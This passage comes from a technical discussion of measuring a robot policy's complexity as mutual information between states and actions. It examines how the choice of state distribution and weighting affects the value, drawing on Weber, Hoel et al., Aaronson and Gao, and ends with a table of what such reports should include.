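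Weber points out that 15.2 bits is the value if all the variants are equally common, although the comparison was meant to use actual variation. Real frequencies are almost certainly unequal and would give a lower value. His more basic objection to actual frequencies is that they depend so much on the population that comparisons across contexts become difficult. He also objects to giving equal weight to everything physically possible, since this includes far-fetched cases, such as somebody rewriting a cell's genetic code after every step of building a protein.

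Weber counts only relevant variation, meaning states that natural processes could produce with a non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. For a robot, these would be the states that could plausibly arise in use, which excludes most arrangements of pixels. This is a sensible way to choose the states, but it doesn't determine how to weight them. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of LRR and LLR even when all three states are relevant and occur.

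*Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) uses effective information, which is the mutual information between a system's present and next state when an experimenter sets the present state to each possible value equally often. These uniform weights make the value independent of how often the system visits each state. But the value then depends on how one describes the states, so a coarse description can have more effective information than a detailed one.

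For example, take the earlier lamp with nine shades of red and one of green. With equal weights on all ten shades, the obedient robot has a complexity of 0.469 bits. If we merge the reds and weight the two colours equally, its complexity rises to 1 bit, because red's share of the weight drops from nine tenths to one half.

Aaronson objects to this change in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. He argues that the weight of a merged state should be the sum of the weights of the states it contains, as the proof of the data-processing inequality assumes. Red would then keep its weight of nine tenths, and the value would be 0.469 bits under either description. A defender of uniform weights can point out that an experimenter is free to set the colours equally often. But the experimenter could also give green half the weight in the detailed description, and the value would then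 be 1 bit there too.

Gao and colleagues have related objections to uniform weights. Adding a copy of an existing state changes the complexity under uniform weights but not the capacity, and the complexity also depends on the scale used to measure the state. Suppose a robot turns left if the brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.5. Its complexity is 1 bit if the brightness is uniformly distributed. If a researcher records the cube of the brightness and treats that as uniformly distributed instead, only 12.5% of the turns are to the left, and the complexity is 0.544 bits.

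No choice of weights avoids all of these objections. *Consilience in Causation* compares many causal measures and notes that each implicitly requires a distribution over interventions. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* makes the choice of distribution explicit, generalizing an earlier measure of specificity that allowed only uniform interventions.

Reporting a policy's complexity over a range of plausible state distributions seems better than reporting it for a single one. If people block the delivery robot's way between 0.1% and 5% of the time, the complexity of its policy is between 0.011 and 0.286 bits. The ends of the range are easy to find in this example. In general, the mutual information is concave in d, so its minimum over all mixtures of several distributions can be found by checking each of those distributions. The maximum may be at a mixture, which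 a version of the capacity calculation restricted to those mixtures can find.

### What to report

To interpret a value of I(S;A), a reader needs the state description, the source of the state distribution, the bins or noise level, and the value under at least one other distribution. A short table is enough to report these for the corridor robot.

| Item | Corridor robot |
|---|---|
| State description | The cell, plus the lamp's colour at the junction (11 states) |
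| Source of the state distribution | Average over an episode that starts in the first cell and stops at the goal |
| Bins or noise | None: three discrete actions and a deterministic policy |
| Policy complexity | 0.569 bits per decision |
| Under another distribution | 0.866 bits with uniform weights over the 11 states |

The state description should list anything the policy can respond to that the state leaves out, such as memory or which side currently gives double the reward. For the state distribution, it helps to say where runs start, whether later steps get less weight, and whether steps after reaching the goal count. It also helps to say whether the mutual information is per decision or per episode.

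With continuous actions, a mutual information value means little without the noise level. Researchers who use bins should report the number of bins and their width on each axis, with units, and whether each motor had its own bins. For estimates from recorded data, they should also report the number of observations and the estimator.

The best choice for the other distribution depends on the claim. If the claim is that one policy is simpler than another, the report should evaluate each policy on the other's states, which completes the two-by-two table. If the claim is about what an agent will do after training, the states expected in deployment are a better choice. Either way, the report should give the share of the weight on states the policy never visited in training. For the passage robot under uniform weights, that share is 11 of 31 states, or 35%, and those states raised its complexity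 from 0 to 0.463 bits.
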